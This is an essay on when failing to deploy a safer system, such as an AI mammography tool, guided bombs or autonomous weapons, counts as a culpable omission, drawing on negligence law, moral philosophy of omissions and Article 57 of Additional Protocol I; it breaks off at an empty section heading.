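# When failing to deploy a safer AI system becomes a culpable omission

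## What it means to be at fault for not using a safer system

A culpable omission is a failure to act for which a person can fairly be blamed because they had a duty to act, could have acted, and knew or should have known what was at stake. Most writing on AI and responsibility concerns harm caused by systems in use. The opposite problem arises when someone has, or could have, an AI system that would reduce the harm from some activity, but doesn't use it, and the harm happens. Lawyers face this problem in negligence claims, and philosophers study it in the theory of omissions. An older version appears in the law of war, where lawyers dispute whether an armed force that owns guided bombs must use them.

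Suppose a hospital bought an AI tool last year to read mammograms at its breast-screening clinic. Staff tested it on five years of old scans, and it flagged many cancers that the clinic's radiologists had missed, with few extra false alarms. The software is installed, but the clinic has not started using it for new scans. In March, Ruth Dale comes for screening, and two radiologists read her scan as clear. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and the year after that she dies. When someone later runs the tool on her March scan, it marks the site of the cancer.

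The hospital is hypothetical, but tools like this exist. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported reading of their scans or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, with no significant rise in false positives. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 2026 legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, Lavy, Munden and colleagues concluded that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. One of their examples, as the law firm Browne Jacobson reports in *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is a radiologist who does not use an extremely effective cancer-detection system available at a reasonable cost.

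### Omission, negligence and blame

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for US criminal statutes, defines an omission too broadly, as "a failure to act". That would cover the town's bus drivers as well as the hospital, since neither switched on the tool, but nobody would say that the drivers omitted to. In *Absence of action*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke (2012) gives the example of forgetting to buy milk on the way home. His not stopping at the shop counts as an omission only because he had something like an earlier intention to stop. He later argued more generally that a person omits to do something only where some norm, standard or ideal calls for it, as Nelkin and Rickless explain in *Omissions*, their review of his 2014 book of that name. The clinic, unlike the bus drivers, had undertaken to look for cancer in Ruth Dale's scan.

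Fault also comes in grades, depending on the state of mind behind the omission. Take the hospital's medical director. Under the *Model Penal Code* she acts with purpose, or intention, if she keeps the tool off because she wants patients to come to harm, and with knowledge if she is practically certain that they will. She is reckless if she reads the test results, sees the risk, and puts them in a drawer because training the staff would eat the year's budget. She is negligent if she never reads them, although she should have been aware of the risk. For a crime her lapse would have to be a gross one. A civil claim needs less: in Browne Jacobson's summary, a duty of care, conduct below the required standard, and foreseeable harm as a result. Negligence, then, is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take, whether or not the person noticed the danger.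 (How much care is reasonable is a further matter, for which American judges have the Hand formula, a weighing of a precaution's burden against the harm it would probably prevent.)

When a decision affects many people, recklessness is harder to distinguish from knowledge. If the director's clinic screens 20,000 women a year and the MASAI figures hold there, leaving the tool off means screening will miss about 28 cancers a year that it could have found. She cannot say which women's cancers will be missed, and finding a cancer early does not always save a life. But since she can expect some to be missed every year, it would be odd to say she is merely running a risk.

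A person can also act wrongly without being blameworthy. Suppose the director had ordered the tool turned on, and a faulty status page showed her every morning that it was running. Ruth Dale still did not get the reading she should have had. But the director has an excuse, which *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes as a consideration that blocks blame for an act that remains wrong. Some philosophers think a person can also be blameworthy without acting wrongly. Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman tie blame to what a person believes she is doing. On their view, a director who believes the tool would save lives, and keeps it off to spite the vendor, is blameworthy even if the tool turns out to be useless.

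### The conditions, with one fact changed at a time

It is fair to blame the hospital for Ruth Dale's death only if it had a duty to act, it was able to act, it knew what was at stake or failed to find out, and acting would have made a difference.

Suppose the tool belonged instead to a university laboratory across the road, which built it and has never had anything to do with Ruth Dale. Even if the laboratory's staff knew how good the tool was and could have run her scan through it, in English law they would ordinarily owe her no duty to do so. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) shows how far that rule goes. On the facts the court assumed, police came to a crash on an icy road, cleared the debris, took away the "slow" sign they had put up, and left without doing anything about the ice. Some twenty minutes later another driver skidded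 on it and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died. Tindall's widow lost. Although the officers were professional rescuers and had failed to protect her husband, they had not made matters worse, had not taken on responsibility for other drivers, and did not control the ice.

A moral duty can reach further than a legal one, and many people would blame those officers. The hospital's position is different from theirs because it had accepted Ruth Dale as a patient. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, a 1960s case about a night watchman whom a hospital sent home with arsenic poisoning, the judge contrasted a casualty department that shuts its doors with one that has let the patient in. The hospital also cannot pass its duty to a software supplier, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) makes clear for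 National Health Service trusts. A duty to use this particular tool goes a step further than a duty to treat Dale with care. As Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI*, Lavy and colleagues take that step by regarding the choice as the same one a professional faces with any other tool.

The director was unable to use the safer system if, on the morning of the scan, the vendor's licence server was down and nobody could have started the software. Under the *Model Penal Code*, nobody is guilty for omitting an act they were physically incapable of performing. Clarke goes further and denies that there is an omission at all. On this view, someone who forgets to drive to the shop when the car's battery was dead anyway fails to go but does not omit to go. The director may also have had no intention of using the tool that day and not known that the server was down. Nelkin and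 Rickless discuss a similar case, in which John sees a child struggling in the water, thinks he could easily save them, and decides not to. Unknown to him, there are sharks in the water that would have eaten him if he had gone in. One can think very badly of John without holding him responsible for the child's not being saved.

Being unable to act may not excuse a person when the obstacle lies in their own decision-making. Suppose a child is drowning and John never seriously considers a rescue. Had he done so, someone monitoring his thoughts would have made him decide against it. Some philosophers hold John responsible even though he could not have saved the child. Inability can also result from an earlier choice. A hospital may truthfully say that it had no trained staff on the day, but if its own earlier decision caused the shortage, it is to blame for that decision.

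Suppose next that the hospital had never tested the tool and that nobody had published anything on it until after Ruth Dale's scan. The director then had no way to know what she was leaving out, so she is excused. If the results lay unread on her desk, most people would say that she has no excuse, because she was at fault for not knowing. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have an argument that challenges this judgment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Someone who does wrong from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. She is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from some earlier act or omission, such as throwing away a report, for which she is also to blame. If she did that in ignorance too, she must also be to blame for that earlier ignorance. The chain ends only at a moment when she did what she believed at the time to be wrong, all things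 considered. Such moments are probably rare, so much everyday blame would be unwarranted.

The main reply that bears on forgotten tools is that people can be at fault for what they didn't know if they could have known it. George Sher's example is a mother who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children, is delayed for hours by a mix-up at the school, and forgets the dog. She bore it no ill will, and leaving it for a few minutes was not wrong. Many people still blame her because she could and should have remembered. An engineer is in the same position if they turn off the mammogram tool for an update, get busy with a burst pipe, and forget to turn it back on. Courts accept this reply whenever they find someone negligent, and the definition of culpable omission also reflects it by including what a person "should have known".

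Fault also depends on what a person should have known. Clarke suggests that this standard depends partly on how often the person has succeeded before. Nelkin and Rickless object that someone with a good memory who has seldom used it would then be judged too leniently. The objection is stronger for institutions. A hospital that had never read a test report could hardly fall below its own record, so the standard has to come from what competent hospitals do. Institutions also deserve less sympathy than a forgetful individual, because they can assign someone to read the reports.

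The last requirement is that the omission made a difference. Clarke thinks that an omission is usually an absence rather than an event. A death results from an omission, roughly, if the person would have lived had someone acted. If Ruth Dale's cancer had left no trace on the scan that the tool could have picked up, failing to use the tool would have made no difference. Similarly, in *Barnett*, the hospital breached its duty to a night watchman, but his widow's claim failed because he would have died whatever it did. A lost chance is not enough either. According to the Law Gazette, a patient has to show that proper care would more likely than not have left them appreciably better off.

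This is a real hurdle for cancers like hers. An interval cancer is one that turns up between screening rounds, after a clear scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 but not in the other 82, even knowing the outcome. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, even the newest version of one tool gave its highest risk score to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Ruth Dale's family has an advantage because the hospital kept her scan and somebody ran the tool on it. Mandagere reports that Lavy and colleagues expect experts to fill some gaps in the evidence with experiments of this kind.

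An AI tool's flag does not help a patient if doctors ignore it. The trade site DOTmed described a programme in which AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Clinicians called back 4.6% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those that only a radiologist had flagged. Many of those flags may have been false alarms, so the figures do not show how likely a woman with cancer was to be called back, but they are a reason not to assume that clinicians will act on the tool's flags. If using the tool would have made no difference, the hospital may still be to blame for leaving it off, but not for the death.

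### Safer than what, and withheld by whom

A system is safer if people can expect it to cause less harm than whatever would otherwise do the same task. That existing practice is the baseline, and "safer" can refer to at least three different baselines.

A claim that an AI tool is safer than people depends on which people it was compared with, and how many. Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor*, a local radio station's report on a British study of 115,000 scans, says the AI did better than a single specialist. British screening uses two readers and a third to settle disagreements, so outperforming one reader doesn't show that the AI outperforms the clinic. In MASAI, the baseline was two radiologists, and it was radiologists working with AI who outperformed them.

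The tool may instead be safer than an older tool. If Ruth Dale's clinic already ran an earlier program that circles suspicious spots, the baseline is the radiologists plus that program, and the new tool's advantage may be much smaller. The argument about guided and unguided bombs is a comparison of this kind.

A system may also be safer than an earlier AI model, but the gain can differ between groups of patients. In the study of interval cancers, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the older version. The older version gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, and the newer version did no better. A hospital that delayed the upgrade would have let down some women, though probably not one like Ruth Dale.

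Who withholds the system matters as much, because it changes which of the conditions is in doubt. The hospital is a user that does not adopt the tool. If a developer has finished and tested the tool but will not release it, the hospital cannot use it. The developer can release it and knows more about it than anyone, but has no patients. A regulator can also refuse to permit a use. Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy without licensed professionals, as the trade publication AJMC (2026) reports. A regulator does not treat patients or build tools, and may know only what developers choose to send it, but its refusal binds everyone else.

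A further distinction, which cuts across the others, is between omitted precautions and pure omissions. Someone omits a precaution when they leave out a safety measure while carrying on an activity that itself endangers others, as when a haulage firm sends out lorries with the automatic braking disabled. A pure omission is a failure to prevent a harm that one has done nothing to bring about, as with the laboratory across the road. The Supreme Court drew a similar contrast in *Tindall* between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. Ruth Dale's hospital is hard to place because it did not cause her cancer but did give her an all-clear, and a woman with an all-clear may wait longer before she sees a doctor about a lump. A court can leave the point open, since the hospital owed her care either way, but moral philosophers have to address it because they have long disputed whether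 allowing harm is less wrong than doing it.

If a user, developer or regulator could have deployed a safer AI system but did not, when are they to blame for the harm that followed?

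## Whether an army that has guided bombs must use them

An air force that drops unguided bombs on a town when it has guided ones in stock omits a precaution in an activity that endangers other people. Unlike the laboratory across the road from Ruth Dale's hospital, it cannot claim that it had nothing to do with the harm, because it dropped the bombs. Since the Gulf War of 1991, international lawyers have argued over whether the law of war obliges such an air force to use the guided bombs. Nobody thinks it has to bomb, so any duty would apply only if it attacks, and would require it to attack in the less harmful way.

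### How bombs became accurate

A precision-guided munition is a bomb, missile or shell that can change course after release to reach its aimpoint. The usual measure of its accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius around the aimpoint within which half the bombs should land. The law professor Oren Gross reports in *The New Way of War* (2016) that in the autumn of 1944, a fighter-bomber releasing its bomb from medium altitude in a 40-degree dive had a circular error probable of about 305 metres. The true figure was probably larger, because the official statistics left out every bomb that landed more than 3,000 feet away. In an essay for the website Just Security, Gross gave a figure of about three metres for the guided bombs used in the campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999.

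The less accurate the bombing, the more bombs fall on people near the target. If misses scatter around the aimpoint in a bell curve, the share of bombs landing within a distance r is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²), where CEP is the circular error probable. With the 1944 figure, about one bomb in 1,300 lands within ten metres of the aimpoint. With a circular error probable of three metres, all but about one in 2,000 do. The pilot of 1944 needed many bombs to hit a small target, and nearly all of them fell on something else. Heavy bombers were even less accurate. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, put the circular error probable of the American B-17 at roughly 3,300 feet, or a kilometre. An air force had to send 1,500 of these aircraft with 9,000 bombs to be fairly sure of destroying a single point.

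Guided bombs made up only 8.8% of the bombs and missiles used against Iraq in 1991. The share had risen to 35% by the Kosovo campaign of 1999, according to the US Air Force lawyer Edward Lucas in *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage* (2003). Markham and Schmitt give 65% for the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68% for Iraq in 2003. Much of the increase came from a cheap tail kit (about $22,000) that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Half the bombs fitted with it landed within twenty feet of the aimpoint when dropped from as far as fifteen miles away.

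The kit also worked in bad weather because it steered by satellite. Most earlier guided bombs followed a laser beam that somebody had to keep pointed at the target, and cloud or smoke could block the beam. Over Kosovo, where cloud was heavy for about two thirds of the campaign, British crews managed to use their laser-guided bombs on only 24% of their missions.

Even a perfectly accurate bomb can hit the wrong people. American aircraft twice struck Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan because they had been wrongly chosen as targets. Markham and Schmitt point out that the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. A guided bomb that loses its guidance can also land further from the target than an unguided one, since crews release it from so far away. Lucas thinks such failures are too rare to justify using unguided bombs in a town, but they affect how the duty should be worded.

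### What Article 57 requires

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both accept its core rules on targeting as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

Under Article 57, the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must use the best means reasonably available to their army, though Quéguiner (2006) explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the army is not obliged to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. If planners are in doubt, they must get more information before they attack. Commentators disagree about how much doubt may remain. Some want near certainty, while Markham and Schmitt would let a commander go ahead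 if a reasonable soldier who had exhausted the available checks would do the same.

The planners must then take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The argument about guided bombs is mostly about this requirement. Quéguiner, who was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, shows that it covers much more than the choice of weapon. During the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries at times when the workers were away. In 1991, pilots attacking bridges in Iraqi towns were advised to approach from an angle at which a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. Precautions like these require few resources and no new technology.

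If the attack would still harm civilians, the rule of proportionality forbids it when the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the planners expect. Gross stresses that the duty to take precautions applies even when the harm would not be excessive. Suppose an attack would kill ten civilians and the target is important enough that those deaths would not be excessive. If a different bomb would do the same job and kill two, the attacker must still use that bomb instead.

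Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Quéguiner's example is an enemy telephone network, which an air force can disable by bombing an exchange in a city or by cutting the lines far outside it. But Markham and Schmitt would not require an attacker to choose a heavily defended target in empty country over a lightly defended one near houses, even if destroying either would be equally useful.

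Anyone who learns during an attack that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, must call it off. Guided weapons have extended this duty beyond release. In April 1999 a NATO pilot who had launched a weapon at a radar site noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon into some woods.

A precaution is "feasible" if it is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Markham and Schmitt treat this as a test of what a reasonable soldier would have done in the same position, with the information reasonably available. The soldier may take into account how many guided weapons there are, who else needs the surveillance aircraft, and how much a precaution would endanger friendly forces. The test is close to the negligence test applied to the hospital's medical director, except that the attacker's interest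 in winning counts as a reason for omitting a precaution.

### The arguments for and against a duty

Writing in 1992, after the first Gulf War, Danielle Infeld concluded that an army with guided bombs has no duty to use them. In the passage that Quéguiner quotes, she argues that the law of war defines legitimate targets but leaves the choice of weapon to the attacker, subject to proportionality. Her practical reason was that the most precise weapon does not always do the least harm to civilians. Markham and Schmitt list her among those who claim a duty exists, but in the passages in Quéguiner and Lucas she argues against one.

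Her legal argument is hard to reconcile with Article 57. Quéguiner objects that if proportionality were the only limit, the separate requirement to minimise harm through the choice of weapons would be redundant. This seems right for any state that accepts the article. Her practical reason is also weaker now. Lucas points out that she was writing about bombs that needed clear weather, and that satellite guidance removed much of that problem within a decade.

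Gross mentions that an unguided helicopter cannon may be more accurate than a laser-guided missile on a city street where concrete dust hangs in the air, or against a building with a lot of glass, which reflects the beam like a mirror instead of making the diffuse spot the missile needs. A rule that commanders must always use precision-guided weapons would therefore sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. The duty has to be to use whichever weapon is expected to cause the least harm in the circumstances, which is usually the guided bomb.

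In 2000, after Kosovo, Stuart Belt argued that customary law had come to require guided munitions in urban areas, a narrower duty than the one Infeld had rejected. To establish such a custom, one must show that states generally follow the practice and that they do so because they think the law demands it. Lucas doubts that states use guided weapons for that reason. The American doctrine he examined recommends them mainly because they destroy targets efficiently and with less risk to the attacker, and treats fewer civilian casualties as a secondary benefit. The evidence for a worldwide custom is also weak because, according to Marchant's *Know Your Enemy* (2019), only the United States, Britain and France could deliver guided munitions during the Kosovo campaign.

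Gross grants all of this, and accepts that no treaty or custom requires the use of armed drones on the battlefield, but he still argues for a duty to use them. He starts from the principle that soldiers must make a positive effort to prevent civilian deaths, not just refrain from intending them. How much effort the law can demand depends on what an armed force can do. A force with drones can watch a target for hours, pick the moment when the fewest civilians are near, and strike accurately with a small weapon. He concludes that if drones reduce civilian harm compared with the alternatives, existing principles already create a duty to use them.

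The weak point in this argument is its condition that drones reduce harm to civilians. Gross himself lists ways in which drone strikes go wrong, including faulty intelligence and operators who zoom in so closely that they miss civilians walking into the area. He also notes that confidence in a weapon's accuracy may lead commanders to attack in crowded places they would otherwise have avoided. A drone strike could then be safer than a bombing raid on the same house but still leave civilians worse off, if nobody would have ordered the raid. For such reasons, he wants lawyers to work out the scope of the duty case by case.

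On the other side, Lucas rejects any blanket duty to use guided bombs in towns, and the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein went further. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Markham and Schmitt, that no belligerent has to use expensive smart bombs "where cheaper 'dumb bombs' will do". If "will do" means that the cheaper bomb would destroy the target and kill no more civilians, hardly anyone would disagree with him. If it means only that the bomb would destroy the target, even if it also destroyed the flats next door, then Article 57 seems to require the guided bomb wherever using it is feasible. The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, which a group of experts led by Dinstein produced, is more moderate. It does not oblige states to own guided weapons, but it applies the duty of feasible precautions to those that do.

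Markham and Schmitt state this middle position clearly. A state has no duty to acquire guided weapons, but once it has them, its forces must use them whenever that is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. When guided weapons are scarce, a commander may save some for later operations. The standard example is a coming fight in a city.

Quéguiner agrees that states need not buy guided weapons, even if they can afford them, and that they must use the ones they have wherever practically possible. Lucas takes nearly the same position. He rejects a general duty but accepts that the law may require a guided bomb in a particular case. The lawyers who say there is no duty mostly mean that the duty is not automatic.

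### A commander with ten guided bombs

Suppose a commander has ten guided bombs and several hundred unguided ones. She has orders to destroy an ammunition depot in open country, where no civilians live for miles, and a headquarters in a town, across the street from flats. Her staff estimate that four guided bombs would destroy the headquarters and kill two civilians, while sixty unguided bombs would destroy it and kill thirty. Destroying the depot would take all ten guided bombs or about a hundred unguided ones.

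If she has nothing else to plan for, she should send four guided bombs to the town and use unguided ones on the depot. There are no civilians at the depot, so accuracy there would spare nobody, and Gross accepts that the law does not require it in such cases. If she uses all ten guided bombs on the depot to save her crews some flying, and bombs the headquarters with unguided ones, she has failed to take a feasible precaution, and twenty-eight people will probably die unnecessarily.

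Now suppose that her army will enter a city next week, that no more guided bombs will arrive before then, and that each one used there would spare an expected twelve people, compared with seven in the town. Using four in the town today would spare 28 people, but using them in the city would spare 48, so she has a good reason to hold them back.

That reason alone does not permit the raid with sixty unguided bombs. If thirty deaths would be excessive for a target of this value, she must leave the headquarters alone, however short of guided bombs she is. She also has to consider waiting, because Article 57 covers the timing of an attack. If forty more guided bombs are due on Friday and the headquarters will still be there on Saturday, bombing it with unguided ones on Thursday would be very hard to justify.

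In a harder case that Lucas discusses, a commander has one guided bomb left and must attack two targets. One is heavily defended and has no civilians near it. The other is lightly defended and no more important, but civilians live all around it. Lucas thinks the commander is allowed to use the guided bomb on the heavily defended target, since the crew can release it from a safe distance, and to attack the other with unguided bombs, even though more civilians will die.

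If there were guns around the depot in the invented example, the same reasoning could mean accepting 28 extra civilian deaths to protect a few aircrews. Under the commentary to the *Air and Missile Warfare Manual*, a commander can reject a precaution that would put crews at excessive risk, but crews have to accept some risk for the sake of civilians, and nobody has worked out how much. Lucas's answer also depends heavily on his assumption that the commander must attack both targets. Without it, she could destroy the depot with the guided bombs and leave the headquarters until she has more of them.

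Finally, suppose her government never bought any guided bombs. She breaks no rule by using unguided ones, provided she takes the other precautions available to her and the expected harm is not excessive. Most people would be less lenient with a hospital that lacked trained staff because of its own earlier decision. A state that leaves its air force without guided bombs has made a similar decision, but international law does not require it to justify that decision.

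### Cost, stockpiles and incentives

Gross favours a duty to use more accurate weapons but raises several difficulties for it. The most obvious is cost. This is not much of an obstacle for the tail kits. Four cost about $88,000, so the commander's air force in the invented example would pay roughly $3,100 for each life it expected to spare. But Gross puts the price of an advanced Tomahawk cruise missile at about $1.5 million, and no air force can fire those at every target near a house. Markham and Schmitt list scarcity and danger to friendly forces among the military considerations that can make a precaution infeasible, but they don't mention price. Price still matters in practice because expensive weapons are scarce.

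Gross also asks whether an armed force would have to use up all its accurate weapons before using any others. Lucas answers that it would not, as do Markham and Schmitt. The example of the city shows why, since using up the accurate weapons early could increase the total number of civilian deaths. Commanders could give "we were saving them" as an excuse in every case, but one can test it by asking whether they had really planned the later operation, how many bombs it needed, and when they expected new supplies.

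Air forces often deplete their stocks of guided weapons for reasons that have little to do with civilians. In the first weeks of the Kosovo campaign, NATO used guided weapons almost exclusively, then used a larger share of unguided ones when the big bombers arrived. Lucas describes a general American approach of firing a small number of costly long-range weapons first and moving to cheaper ones as enemy air defences weaken. An air force that has done this can later say truthfully that it has few guided weapons left for attacking a town.

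A similar problem arises if an army has guided bombs but something such as smoke or enemy jamming stops them from working. Gross wonders whether the attacker would then have to give up the attack, which would make the target immune. Lucas thinks the attacker can use less precise methods if the target needs to be destroyed promptly and the civilian harm would be proportionate.

If an army must use the guided bombs it owns but has no duty to acquire them, a government can limit its legal obligations by not buying any. Of the objections to a duty to use guided bombs, this one applies most widely outside the law of war. A hospital would have the same incentive not to buy a mammogram tool if it could be liable for leaving one switched off but never for failing to buy one.

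Quéguiner replies that states buy guided weapons mainly for their military advantages, and that a legal duty to use them does not remove those advantages. The history supports him. Over Kosovo, guided weapons made up 35% of the weapons used but accounted for 74% of the targets destroyed. Britain, which had trouble with cloud there, had a laser-guided bomb with added satellite navigation in service by October 2001. Lucas also found guided weapons under development in China, Iran, Israel and South Africa, which do not all favour the strictest reading of Article 57. But Quéguiner's reply works only because the safer weapon is also more effective. If a precaution protected other people and did nothing for its owner, the incentive not to acquire it would be much stronger.

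Obliging states to buy guided weapons as well would remove the incentive. Schmitt once considered tying such an obligation to a percentage of national product or the defence budget, but doubted that governments would accept a limit on how they set their budgets. Gross thinks a duty to use drones may extend logically to a duty to develop or procure them, and asks whether states that have the technology would then have to share it with those that don't, but he leaves both questions open. He also asks whether a state's reasons for not buying should matter. A country that expects no wars seems less open to criticism than one that fights often and would rather spend the money elsewhere, but the present rule treats them alike.

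A duty to use the guided bombs a state has would weigh more heavily on rich states than on poor ones, although the law of war is supposed to apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war and whoever is stronger. Dinstein thought that demanding more of technologically advanced states would introduce an unacceptable bias, and Nathan Canestaro, an American writer on air war, found it illogical to hold a handful of countries to a higher standard because they own precision weapons. But requiring every state to use guided bombs or drones would be worse, because a poor country might be unable to defend itself lawfully, or would ignore the rule.

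Quéguiner answers that the word "feasible" already allows for differences in wealth and technology. The same rule binds both sides, but it requires more of the side that can do more. A village clinic and a large teaching hospital both owe their patients reasonable care, and nobody thinks it unfair that the hospital must do more. The rule also exists to protect the people being bombed. It would be strange to tell them that their attacker could easily have spared them but didn't have to because their own army lacked equally good weapons. Gross thinks interpreting "feasible" this way is much more realistic than trying to negotiate a treaty with separate rules for rich and poor, which states would be unlikely to sign.

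### What states do and what their manuals require

In the Kosovo campaign, the best-documented test, states did not act as though guided bombs were compulsory. About two thirds of the weapons NATO used were unguided, although it was fighting to protect civilians and its members were extremely anxious about killing them. NATO also kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect the crews. It flew more than 38,000 sorties without losing anyone in combat, but Gross notes that the height made unguided bombs less accurate and harm to civilians more likely. An air force that flies high with unguided bombs omits two precautions, and each omission makes the other more dangerous.

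A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and reported in 2000. In the passage that Lucas quotes, it observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian injury differently. This makes it hard to show that a particular commander was at fault, because the commander can nearly always name some military reason for the choice of bomb, and the law does not fix how much that reason should count.

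The same tribunal did hold, in *Martić* (2007), that firing unguided rockets with a wide scatter into a densely populated area was an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. So a weapon can be too inaccurate to use lawfully in a town, whether or not the attacker has a better one. For weapons more accurate than that, Gross does not expect criminal prosecutions for failing to use the best one available, at least at first, because the duty is too poorly defined. He looks instead to claims against states and to reports by organisations that monitor wars.

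Russia's practice has been less consistent than NATO's. A US Marine Corps assessment of the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, found that Russian forces used guided weapons extensively against bridges, road junctions and buildings when the weather allowed. One observer of the second war reported in 2002 that the air force had no guided munitions, and that 90% of its combat sorties used unguided fuel-air explosives or cluster bombs. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Lucas warns that information is sparse. If the second is even roughly right, it is further evidence against Belt's claim that a worldwide custom had formed by 2000.

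Military manuals are a better guide to what governments think the law requires, and they have moved towards the middle position. The Australian manual of 1994 leaves the choice of weapon to the commander and does not require a force that has guided weapons to prefer them, even where conventional ones may cause civilian harm. The German manual of 2013, which Marchant quotes, also contains no general obligation to use guided munitions, but it says that a force may sometimes need them to meet its duty to distinguish civilians from military targets or to minimise harm to civilians. The British manual says that smart bombs have not made dumb ones unlawful, but that developing technology changes the standard for commanders' choice of munitions.

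Markham and Schmitt expect that standard to keep rising. A B-17 crew whose bombs landed a kilometre from the aimpoint was doing about as well as anyone could in 1944, but Markham and Schmitt think a force that bombed so inaccurately today would be attacking indiscriminately. They find it plausible that lawyers will one day regard all unguided aerial bombing as indiscriminate. States would still have no duty to acquire guided weapons, but any state that wanted to bomb from the air would need them.

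## Whether the duty extends to AI in targeting

Article 57 covers every means of attack, so a duty to use the less harmful weapon could apply to AI as well as to guided bombs. AI enters targeting mainly through two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are as simple as a mine and contain no AI. An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or weapons to a person, who decides. Lawyers have mostly debated autonomous weapons, although the best-known AI tools in the recent wars in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems.

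### From a limit on autonomous weapons to a duty to use them

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied that Article 57 already restricts them. It forbids using an autonomous weapon that would probably harm more civilians than a human-controlled one, if the human-controlled weapon is just as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk.

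They then used the same rule to argue against the ban. An autonomous weapon might have better sensors than any crewed aircraft available, carry non-lethal arms, or decide better than a person where conditions change quickly. If a ban took that weapon away, the attacker could lawfully use the human-controlled one instead, provided the harm was proportionate, and more civilians would be at risk.

This argument does not yet establish a duty to use AI. The chance that a machine may sometimes do less harm is enough to oppose a complete ban, but blaming a commander for not using one requires showing that it would probably have done less harm in that particular attack, and that she had good reason to think so at the time. She must also have had the system in stock, since states have no duty to acquire one, and have been able to use it without losing much military advantage or needing it more elsewhere.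 The system itself must be lawful. The attack must also be one she would have made anyway, because otherwise the right comparison is with no attack. If all these conditions hold, the rule forbids the human-controlled weapon instead.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the military ethicist Nathan Wood argues that the duty sometimes does extend to AI in targeting. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The target is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises enemy uniforms very reliably, but weapons less so. It would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone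 receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be illegal unless the attacker needs to keep the drone for another mission.

Wood responds to the possible objection that the bomb kills the cleaner because he is near the target, while the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood argues that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. Whoever launches it is attacking the command centre, as they would be if they dropped the bomb, and a bomb cannot distinguish soldiers from cleaners at all.

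This is fairly persuasive as long as the attacker knows roughly how many mistakes the drone will make. Wood assumes she does, but in a real building that would be one of the hardest things to know. His example also leaves out the soldiers who would drop their weapons and raise their hands as the drone went from room to room. Wood accepts in a note that autonomous weapons need some way of sparing people who are out of the fight, or must be used in ways that keep the problem from coming up, but he doesn't explain how this drone would spare them.

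The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 for a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft, on different grounds. In the passage that *Killing from a Safe Distance* quotes, he holds that anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. A drone pilot sits far from the fighting, so a commander who sends a crewed aircraft to do the same job risks the crew's lives needlessly. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, similarly presents drones as protection for the warrior and as essentially no different from weapons that people already accept.

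The duty Strawser describes is owed to one's own soldiers. It would hold even if drones spared no civilians, provided they did not get in the way of fighting justly. It gives little support to AI in particular, because a remote pilot is already safe. Keeping soldiers out of danger does, however, affect what counts as a feasible precaution. NATO's aircraft flew high over Kosovo to protect their crews, and a commander with no crew in danger cannot give that reason for omitting a precaution. Schmitt and Thurnher think autonomous weapons may have an advantage over soldiers in cases of doubt, because a machine does not have to shoot early to protect itself.

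### Human judgement and unpredictability

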